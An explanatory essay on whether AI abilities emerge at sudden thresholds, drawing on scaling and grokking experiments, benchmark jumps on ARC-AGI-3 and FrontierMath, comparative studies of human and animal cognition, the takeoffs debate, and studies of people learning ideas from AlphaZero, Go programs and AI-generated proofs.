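Developers usually train a large model only once, but in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting values. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned a general method and a group that had not, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of the model's worst error in each answer.

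The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Suppose the chance of success at four successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. If someone trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, and they may conclude that there is a threshold between the second and third sizes. Each model either has the method or lacks it, but no particular size is necessary for learning it.

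The models still needed a minimum number of layers. Those with a single layer never learned the general method, however wide the researchers made them, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. This is a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that also requires a minimum number of layers. If a task needs a chain of steps and each layer can do only one, a model with too few layers will fail however much text it trains on. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can sometimes get around this limit, because it runs through all its layers again for each piece of text it writes.

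An emergent ability can be as modest as answering in multiple-choice format. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last part of a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times and retrained it on news and exam questions. Some of the resulting models scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they hadn't learned the format. A model three times larger learned it every time.

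### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines models with 14 million to 410 million parameters to find the cause of sudden jumps in ability. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. All ten training runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, though at different points in training, while some smaller models never learned the task. Each successful model gave the right answer almost no probability until that probability rose sharply over a short period of training.

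During that period, the model learned which earlier pieces of text to draw on. Language models make this choice with components called attention heads. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly, and afterwards they focused on the number to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. This gave the earlier model most of the ability, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the jump.

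In a separate artificial task, the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right pattern from the start. The model then learned smoothly and almost at once. The slow part had been finding a few relevant items among many irrelevant ones.

A model can also start to generalise long after it seems to have finished learning, which researchers call grokking. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the original experiment from 2022. A small model learned a kind of clock arithmetic and soon got every training example right, but almost none of the new ones. The researchers kept training it on the same examples, and much later its accuracy on new examples rose quickly to 100%. It had replaced memorised sums with a general method based on trigonometry.

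Part of the suddenness again comes from scoring. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking looks much less striking when loss is plotted instead of accuracy, and that measurements inside the network can reveal steady progress before the jump. But the delay in generalizing also occurs in language models. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models on five kinds of grammatical rule. The models learned to judge sentences whose key phrase had appeared in a given stretch of their training text before they could judge sentences whose key phrase had not.

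Thresholds may not be the main reason abilities are hard to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 improved predictably as loss fell. Sudden breakthroughs were one of five irregular patterns among the other 28. Scores on the rest were too noisy to predict, had no trend, rose and fell, or got worse as loss fell.

### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

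Most of these experiments used small models, but frontier models have also made sudden jumps on recent benchmarks. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation introduced one of these benchmarks in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of simple grid games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. In March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

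A more widely shared figure, 99.9%, came from another harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. The table separates changes of model from changes in how people ran it. The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The last row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which used the public games instead of the private ones.

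| Comparison | Scores | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 0.43% and 62.7% | the model |
| GPT-6 Astra at low and maximum reasoning effort, standard harness | 17.5% and 62.7% | how much it reasoned |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, standard harness and OpenAI's preferred settings | 62.7% and 98.6% | its memory |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness and OpenAI's preferred settings | 13.3% and 38.3% | its memory |

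The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Letting it keep its reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, nearly tripled its score without changing the model. Better memory and a better model therefore both contributed to the difference between the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the private games and Astra's 99.9%, which many reports compared. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored higher with OpenAI's harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

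The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% doesn't have this problem, but the scoring could exaggerate it. The test divides the number of moves a typical person needs by the number the AI needs, and squares the result. A system that finished every level in 14 times as many moves as a person would score 0.5%, while one that needed 25% more moves would score 64%. A steady gain in efficiency could therefore look like a jump. But ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people, so most of the rise probably came from games that earlier models couldn't work out.

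Training may also have contributed. The foundation credits earlier progress on its puzzles to a new method, reasoning before answering, after years in which larger models alone had brought little improvement. It also suspects that some models had been trained on similar puzzles. A Gemini 3 model, for example, used the puzzles' colour numbering without being told it. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make every game new, but the games remain a narrow test, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize describes Astra as a step change but doesn't claim that it is AGI.

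### The jump on FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks to solve. The best score was reportedly about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, according to *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%.

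The intermediate scores suggest a steep climb more than a single leap. The first three scores are for the 48 original problems that Epoch AI used, and the last is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that faults in two of the original problems, one of them in the automatic grader, had affected earlier scores. Such corrections can raise scores even if the models don't change, but they couldn't explain most of the rise from 38% to 97.6%.

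Access to tools can also raise a model's score in a way that looks like new mathematical ability. When Epoch AI compared many models on the wider FrontierMath set, one of them solved 14 problems that no other model had. It was also the only one that could search the web, which probably explains most of its advantage.

A nearly perfect score is also weak evidence of how a model will do on harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 mathematical questions that nobody had answered by August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. If the problems on a test are all about equally hard, a steadily improving model will go from solving almost none to solving almost all in a short time, and then score close to zero on a harder set. Scores on the Erdős questions could therefore rise just as fast, but we can't predict when from the earlier jump.

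### Whether a smooth loss curve could give warning

Developers can predict loss fairly well from scaling laws, but a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a nearby threshold, because loss is an average over all the text a model processes. Suppose a new ability helps with one piece of text in 100,000 and cuts the loss on those pieces from 5 to 0.5. Average loss falls by 0.000045, far too little to notice. If a model acquires thousands of such abilities at different times, each can arrive suddenly while the average falls smoothly.

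Loss can also fail to reflect changes that come late in training. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) describes language models whose ability to generalise kept improving after training loss had levelled off. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that loss predicts ability, because the overall loss of Du's models was still falling. But Du and colleagues could identify their thresholds only after some models had crossed them. A loss of 2.3 does not show that scores will begin to rise at 2.2, so nobody knows the threshold for an ability that no model has yet.

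More specific warnings may work better. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes training today's weaker models on examples of a task, which makes the ability appear in less capable models. By varying the number of examples, researchers can estimate when a future model will manage the task without this training. Repeating training runs could also help, since a method that one small model in twenty learns may become common in larger ones, but repeating the largest runs would be extremely expensive.

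Both approaches require people to know what to test for. They could work for superhuman theorem-proving, because a computer can check proofs that no person has found. They would be much less useful for a concept that nobody can formulate, since there would be no examples to train on and no partial answers to score.

None of these experiments has found a threshold above the human level. The thresholds they found involve things people already do, such as copying a sequence or following a grammatical rule, and the mechanisms researchers have identified behind some of them are small. If thinking beyond ours needed thousands of such mechanisms, tests of many separate skills would probably show some appearing before the rest. But such thinking could appear between one model and the next, without a visible change in the loss curve, if it depended on one missing mechanism.

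## What human abilities show about thresholds

People who expect a large threshold above the human level usually point to our own species. They argue that if our ancestors crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, a machine might cross the next one. Charles Darwin would have questioned whether our ancestors crossed one at all. In 1871 he called the difference between human and animal minds "one of degree and not of kind", and psychologists still disagree about whether he was right. Laland and Seed (2021) acknowledge in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that what makes human thinking unique is not well understood.

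### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human minds differ from animal minds in kind. They accept that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but they think only humans can compare relations by the roles things play in them. A young child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although neither the animals nor their homes look alike.

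Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and even pigeons have learned versions of a test that seems to require a general idea of sameness. Researchers show an animal two identical objects, AA, and reward it for choosing BB instead of CD. If they show it two different objects, EF, it should choose GH instead of JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without this idea, by judging how varied each picture looks.

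An experiment with two baboons and two people supports them. All four learned the task with sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers reduced the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the icons matched, but fell to chance when they differed. An animal that was measuring variety would behave this way, because two different icons are only slightly more varied than two identical ones.

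In another study, baboons had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 more trials to judge reliably whether two new objects belonged to the same category, so if they had a general concept of "same", it didn't help them much.

The best evidence on the other side came from a chimpanzee named Sarah, who reportedly recognised in 1981 that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Penn and colleagues point out that nobody has replicated this. When other researchers retested Sarah on analogies between coloured shapes, they found that she was counting how many features changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling.

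Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, described most of the published replies as hostile and said that several mentioned flexible reasoning in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thought that Penn and colleagues might be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. An animal can also fail a test because it is bored or doesn't understand what the experimenter wants, so failures are weaker evidence than successes.

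The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Penn and colleagues agree that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and they define the human advantage as the degree to which a mind can work like a system of symbols and rules. A threshold could fit both views if a gradual change in the brain made a new kind of reasoning possible.

### Shapes as short programs

Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, in *Symbols and mental programs* (2022), propose that humans store patterns as short programs made of mental symbols, and that other animals don't. They asked people to remember a path through the eight corners of an octagon. Working memory for places usually holds only five or six, and with irregular paths people made errors more than half the time. A zigzag through the same corners was much easier. It takes only one instruction to describe: cross to the opposite side and move along by one, four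 times. In general, people found paths harder to remember when the shortest program describing them was longer.

A second test used shapes. Participants saw six four-sided figures and had to find the one with a corner out of place. The other five were identical except for size and rotation. People found the odd figure much more easily when the other five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. Twenty baboons had learned the same game with other pictures, but even after long training they did no better with squares than with irregular figures.

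An ordinary image-recognition network predicted the baboons' results well. To predict the results of educated adults, Dehaene and colleagues needed a model that listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides. French preschoolers and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling also did better with regular shapes, and a mixture of the two models fitted their results best. Schooling therefore seems to strengthen the human way of seeing shapes without creating it.

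Baboons are monkeys, however, and apes such as chimpanzees are much more closely related to us. The primatologist Frans de Waal told The New York Times that claims of human "singularity" would have to wait for tests on apes. Dehaene and colleagues also want such tests, and they mention a few results from macaques that conflict with their view.

### How a difference of degree could become one of kind

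Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, defend Darwin but accept that human thinking is qualitatively new. They propose that humans differ from other primates in a single general quantity, the amount of information that a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special ability such as language, tool use or reading other minds. These theories don't explain why people also do much better at simple tasks that need none of those abilities, such as learning to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects.

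| Learner | Trials needed to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials.

A learner that can hold more items in mind can notice new patterns. To notice that ABAB repeats a pair, it has to hold four items in mind, because neither AB nor ABA contains the repetition. A learner with room for three can only memorise what it sees. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule behind a sequence. For sequences of fewer than four or five items, the model generally found no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner would have had no pattern to find. Analogies also need at least four terms, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar".

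This is a threshold in the strict sense, and a single extra item of memory is enough to cross it.

A comparison of a child and a bonobo, who learned language in similar ways from the age of three months, suggests that memory was the bonobo's main problem. During nine months of testing around the age of two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Yet the bonobo could use word order, since he understood that putting water in the coke is different from putting coke in the water. But he had trouble with longer requests that joined two things, such as giving Kelly both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

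The theory of computation offers a more general argument. If a computer's working memory grows too slowly with the length of its input, it can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could handle. With more memory, it can solve problems that were previously impossible for it. For machines with limited memory, further increases usually make more problems solvable, which weakens the comparison between human thought and Turing's universal machine. People can extend their memory with paper, but they still have to notice the pattern.

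Cantlon and Piantadosi think that people are also below some thresholds. Few listeners can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", although it is grammatical and has only nine words. They conclude that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. Their theory doesn't predict where the next important threshold would be, or that there is one as important as the last.

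The theory has two weak points. First, nobody can measure information capacity directly. Researchers estimate it from performance on particular tasks, and it varies with the task, so the theory risks explaining good performance by a capacity inferred only from good performance. Second, chimpanzees sometimes have enough memory to hold four items. After a year of practice at remembering where numbers had flashed on a screen, they generally performed within the human range with five numbers, though they were behind by 65% to 80% with six. If they can hold five items, a limit of three can't be what stops them from finding four-item rules. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that finding a rule also takes fast learning and lasting memories, but then the threshold is less simple than the ABAB example suggests.

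Symbols may help to explain the difference. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do better at comparing relations, probably because a token represents a relation as a single item. Gentner and Christie (2008) argue that humans have both an inborn talent for relations and a language that can express them, and that each strengthens the other. If so, a modest initial advantage could have grown into a large one. *Why language really is not a communication system* puts the vocabulary of trained animals at about 300 words, the same as a three-year-old child's, and that of a six-year-old at about 6,000.

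### Brains and culture

The human brain seems to be an ordinary primate brain on a large scale. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue, counted the cell nuclei, and estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Discover Magazine's *The Long Journey to Complex Thought* objects that the number of neurons can't fully explain human thought, because some regions grew more than others. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that even the growth of the prefrontal cortex, often associated with planning, continues a trend that began in an ancestor we share with other apes.

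A rival explanation is that human abilities come mostly from culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. Penn and colleagues quote an extreme version from Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, who suspected that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from an ape's.

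In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and others tested this idea by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze or understanding a gesture. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social trials the children got about 74% right and the apes only about a third. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and colleagues saw no support for the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, because greater general intelligence should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task.

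This result is weaker evidence against the capacity theory than it first appears. Cantlon and Piantadosi expect the large differences to appear from about the age of three, and Herrmann's children were younger than that. The apes also had to read the signals of another species, while the children read those of their own. And the tests may not detect differences in capacity very well. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that the results of 18 macaques and baboons on these tests were largely comparable to those of apes, which have much bigger brains.

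Culture and individual intelligence may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in similar zoo conditions, but the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. We would expect this if animals that often learn from one another also evolve to learn better alone.

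Evidence from people with damaged or delayed language suggests that language isn't the whole explanation either. Penn and colleagues describe a man with brain damage who could no longer produce or understand sentences and had lost words such as "belief" and "want". He still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's thoughts. But he had learned language before losing it. Deaf children who have invented their own sign languages are better evidence that humans have something innate, because nobody taught them a grammar. The bonobo never got beyond short phrases despite years of language training, so a brain like ours seems to be necessary.

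Crossing a threshold in mental capacity isn't enough to produce new abilities, at least not quickly. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses marks made by the first hunter-gatherers to reach Central Europe. Sequences of these marks could hold about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared more than 30,000 years later. The people who made the marks presumably had the brains for writing and arithmetic, yet their descendants took more than a thousand generations to develop them. A machine that crossed a similar threshold might not show it at once, although machines would not need to wait for new generations to grow up.

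Culture could cross a threshold without a sudden change in any individual mind. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post about how abruptly AI might improve, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy a skill. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying the skill correctly, it passes along a chain of ten people on average. At 95%, the average chain is 20 people, just as halving the failure rate per step doubles the time horizon in Ord's model.

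Suppose that everyone who has a skill teaches it to two others. If each pupil has a 45% chance of learning it, each teacher leaves 0.9 successors on average and the skill dies out. If the chance is 55%, each teacher leaves 1.1 and the skill spreads. Starting from 100 skilled people, 50 rounds of teaching would leave an average of less than one in the first case and nearly 12,000 in the second. An observer who studied only individual pupils would see just a small improvement in how often they learn the skill.

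### How people acquire exact numbers

Every numerate adult has the concept of an exact number such as seven. Very young children don't have it, and some societies manage without it, so researchers can study people with and without the concept.

Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers to ten, much as they would a rhyme. Around 1990 the psychologist Karen Wynn studied what they understood by asking them to hand over a certain number of toys. At first, a child gives one toy when asked for one and a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later the child can also give two, and later three. Then, usually at three and a half or four, children work out that the last number they reach in a count is how many things there are, and they can suddenly give any number they can count to.

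Children start to pass this test for "five", "six" and "seven" at the same time. But the jump in understanding is smaller than this suggests, because later studies found that many children who pass don't yet know that adding one object always leads to the next number word. They may need another year or two to learn that rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that learners need to compare at least four quantities to discover it, so greater capacity may help prepare children to do so. Children also need a list of number words, which they learn from their culture.

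The Pirahã people of Brazil have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues laid out a row of objects and asked Pirahã adults to make a row of the same number. The adults usually got it right while they could see the first row and match the objects one by one. When the researchers hid the row or dropped the objects into a can, their answers became approximate. The adults understood what an exact match was, but without number words they had trouble keeping an exact quantity in mind.

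The Mundurucu, also in Brazil, have number words only up to about five. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues found that Mundurucu speakers could compare large clouds of dots about as well as French adults, but did badly at exact subtraction once the starting number went above four or five. Yet Dehaene and colleagues report that Mundurucu speakers with little or no schooling could predict the rest of an octagon pattern from its first three to five points. These speakers could form mental programs even though they lacked symbols for large exact numbers.

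These people's children could presumably learn to count like anyone else if they grew up with number words, though a visitor who tested only subtraction might have concluded that their brains couldn't handle exact numbers. A whole society can lack a concept that its members are able to learn, which somewhat supports Deutsch's view and that of Boudry and colleagues.

### How much one person can consider at once

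In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues looked for the upper limit on how many interacting factors people can consider together. They asked 30 people who were used to reading statistics to interpret graphs of such interactions. With two factors, for example, fresh cakes might be more popular than frozen ones, but by a larger margin for chocolate than for carrot cake. With three, the size of that difference might depend on whether the cakes were iced. Participants had to consider all the factors together, because dropping one would change the answer.

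People became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that even trained people can process only about four interacting variables at once.

Cantlon and Piantadosi say that children first grasp three-way relations at age five and four-way relations at eleven. Elsewhere they say that children can combine four items in a rule between the ages of three and five, so the ages depend on what counts as a relation. Still, if our advantage over apes comes partly from handling one more relation, a mind that could handle eight might have insights no person would reach unaided. Statistical software already calculates interactions among eight variables, and people can use the results, but they have to examine a few variables at a time.

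In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues found no level above which more ability stopped mattering. A popular idea holds that there is such a threshold, often at an IQ of about 120. The researchers followed up about 2,000 Americans who had scored in the top 1% for their age when they were about 13. 25 years or more later, those from the top quarter of this group were more likely than those from the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published scientific research or obtained a patent.

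This result is evidence against a plateau within the human range, but it doesn't reveal a threshold, since achievement rose across the quarters without an obvious jump. Some of the advantage may have come from universities that selected students with similar tests. The most able participants also worked in fields that other people could learn. Cantlon and Piantadosi caution that differences between species may not have the same causes as differences between people, so the study can't be used to extrapolate from chimpanzees to humans to machines.

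### A modest change and a large increase in power

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. Since then the human brain has roughly tripled in size without much change to its basic plan, and humans have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. Yudkowsky has long used this example to argue that a modest improvement in a mind can make it enormously more powerful. AI developers might therefore make a change that looks routine and get a system far more capable than the last.

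The biological change may not have been modest. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* lists other changes that came with the larger brain, including earlier birth, a longer childhood and a reshaped female pelvis, which had drawbacks of its own. If AI's effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it triples about every six months. Effective compute isn't the same as brain size, but most of these triplings have produced nothing like the change from ape to human. So either size mattered only near a particular threshold or something else mattered more.

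The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a different objection, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes. He argues that evolution favoured chimpanzees that were good at being chimpanzees, which has little to do with science, technology or the skills that later made humans powerful. Natural selection also doesn't favour traits for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation. So simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture may have been possible but not selected for. When the pressures changed, progress was quick because these easy improvements were still available.

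AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. Christiano expects them to find easy improvements as they become possible, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. He still expects much faster AI progress than most people do, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether there will be a sudden jump.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds this plausible but far from conclusive. It gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. Researchers have missed important ideas before. Many gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized early versions in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers also know little about how their networks work internally and may train them on whatever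 is easiest to measure, which could similarly leave important abilities undeveloped.

A reply on the Alignment Forum, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argues that the first figure is too low. Humans evolved from apes, so unless an extraordinarily lucky mutation changed dozens of things at once, some simple changes must have helped. The reply says the important question is whether people would overlook the equivalent changes in AI.

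*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* rejects the comparison between human evolution and AI development. Evolution adjusted how brains learn, but each brain started from scratch, and what it had learned was lost when its owner died. Culture let each generation build on the last, so a sudden increase in human abilities was to be expected. AI developers don't start from scratch each time, and language models learn from a vast store of human writing from the outset, so they already have much of what culture gave our ancestors. Another jump would require removing some other bottleneck.

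### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that if we had never seen an example of cultural learning, we probably would not have predicted that it could produce huge gains in chimpanzees. An observer six million years ago could have measured memory, tool use and copying in every species of ape without finding any sign that the descendants of one would develop physics.

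With the right theory of how skills spread, the observer could have calculated that culture would take off once teachers left more than one successor each. The observer could also have predicted what a fourth item of memory would allow, but only with a mind that already grasped four-item rules. A chimpanzee scientist could have measured the growth of memory without any idea of what it was about to make possible. We would be in the same position if the next threshold involved patterns too large for us to notice, although we could still recognise that a quantity was growing and that growth had once produced a surprise.

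The deeper difficulty is that only one species has built up a technological culture. Stout and Hecht (2017) note that biologists' comparative methods are badly suited to explaining unique events. Biologists can study why birds' beaks differ by comparing many species that evolved separately, but they have no second technological species to compare with humans. Larger brains, longer childhoods, better tools and language all developed together in the human line, so we can't tell from this case alone which of them mattered most. According to *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, some ten thousand generations of evolution in a world shaped by culture have hidden much of the evidence. A trait unusual in people today may be a result of the change instead of its cause.

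The explanations for human abilities have different implications for machines. If capacity was decisive, minds with more of it could cross further thresholds. If the ability to combine symbols freely was decisive, humans may already have taken the last step of that kind. If culture was decisive, the next large change might come when many AI systems learn from one another, even if no single system thinks in a new way. Crows and apes have very different brains but perform similarly on many tests, so roughly that level of ability has evolved more than once. Only humans have gone far beyond it, and their case is weak evidence of how likely that was, because only a species that had done so could ask the question.

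## Whether people can follow what stronger machines find

In chess, Go and parts of mathematics, machines can now do things that no person has managed. Researchers can therefore take something a machine has found and see whether people can learn it, which is a more direct test than comparing species.

Learning what a machine has found could mean checking that the result is correct, or using it, without knowing how the machine reached it. It could also mean following an argument step by step and agreeing with each step. Understanding takes more, because someone who understands a result knows why it holds and can explain it or adapt it to a new problem. The child in Edward's chess example could check the forced checkmate without understanding it.

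### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lacked and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. PNAS published a later version in 2025.

A machine can beat people without having any knowledge they lack. Older chess programs beat world champions mainly by calculating far more moves, using knowledge that people had supplied. Schut and colleagues instead looked for ideas that were new, or that combined familiar ideas in a new way.

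AlphaZero chooses moves using a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search, which plays out possible continuations. The network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position can contain more or less of it. To find the concept behind a plan, they compared the line of play that the search selected with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction along which positions from the selected line scored higher. Many directions might meet this condition, so they chose one that used as few of the numbers as possible, which left out irrelevant information.

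The researchers kept only concepts that were new and teachable. To test for novelty, they compared how the network represented AlphaZero's games with how it represented human games, and kept concepts containing information found only in AlphaZero's. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so greater variety in AlphaZero's games can't explain the difference. To test for teachability, they took another AI that lacked the concept, trained it on example positions, and kept the concept if the examples helped.

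The grandmasters first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated a concept. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions. In one example, most players would continue on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage.

All four players chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. The concepts were often familiar chess ideas, used in positions where they break traditional principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players, unlike AlphaZero, develop fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions.

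With only four players, luck is hard to rule out. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The players may also have got used to the type of puzzle. And they scored for choosing AlphaZero's move, whatever their reason.

The teachability filter is a bigger problem for anyone looking for thoughts that humans can't reach. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another AI couldn't learn from examples, then tested people on what remained. The discarded concepts could easily have included one beyond human reach. The method would also have missed any concept that didn't correspond to a single direction. They conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but the study supports this only for the concepts they taught.

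### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had a decade to learn from superhuman programs. In 2016, AlphaGo surprised commentators with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, which its own network estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo placed the stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players generally considered too far from the edge at that stage because it lets the opponent take the territory in between. Commentators could later explain the move using concepts players already had, such as influence over the centre of the board.

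In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to compare each move with the alternatives. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose soon after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be good. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the improvement came mainly after players could run such programs themselves and examine the continuations the programs considered, and that watching AlphaGo's moves had helped much less.

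Some of the improvement probably comes from memorised openings, and a program that grades moves will give higher marks to players who imitate programs. Professionals still lose to the best programs, and nobody knows how much of the remaining gap comes from calculation and how much from ideas that people haven't learned.

Strong programs also lack some knowledge that people have. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, which a human player would have noticed. He had learned the tactic from another program, which researchers had trained to find weaknesses.

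### Earlier proofs that nobody has read in full

Chess and Go players can test an idea by seeing whether it helps them win. Mathematicians need a proof, and since 1976 they have accepted some proofs that are too long for one person to check.

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that none of them can occur in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists. Most people can follow this strategy, but nobody has worked through all the cases by hand. Later mathematicians reduced the list to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checked the whole argument.

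The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. After several years, a panel of 12 referees was 99% certain that the proof was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales and his collaborators finished a fully computer-checked version in 2014.

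In both cases, people devised the strategy and specified the calculations for the computer to do. In 2026, AI systems began to supply much of the strategy as well.

### A proof with two versions

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had tried to find out whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presents an AI-generated proof that it can. OpenAI released the proof as a written paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

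About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it there took another 17, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. The proof describes a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite, although its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel exactly. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows.

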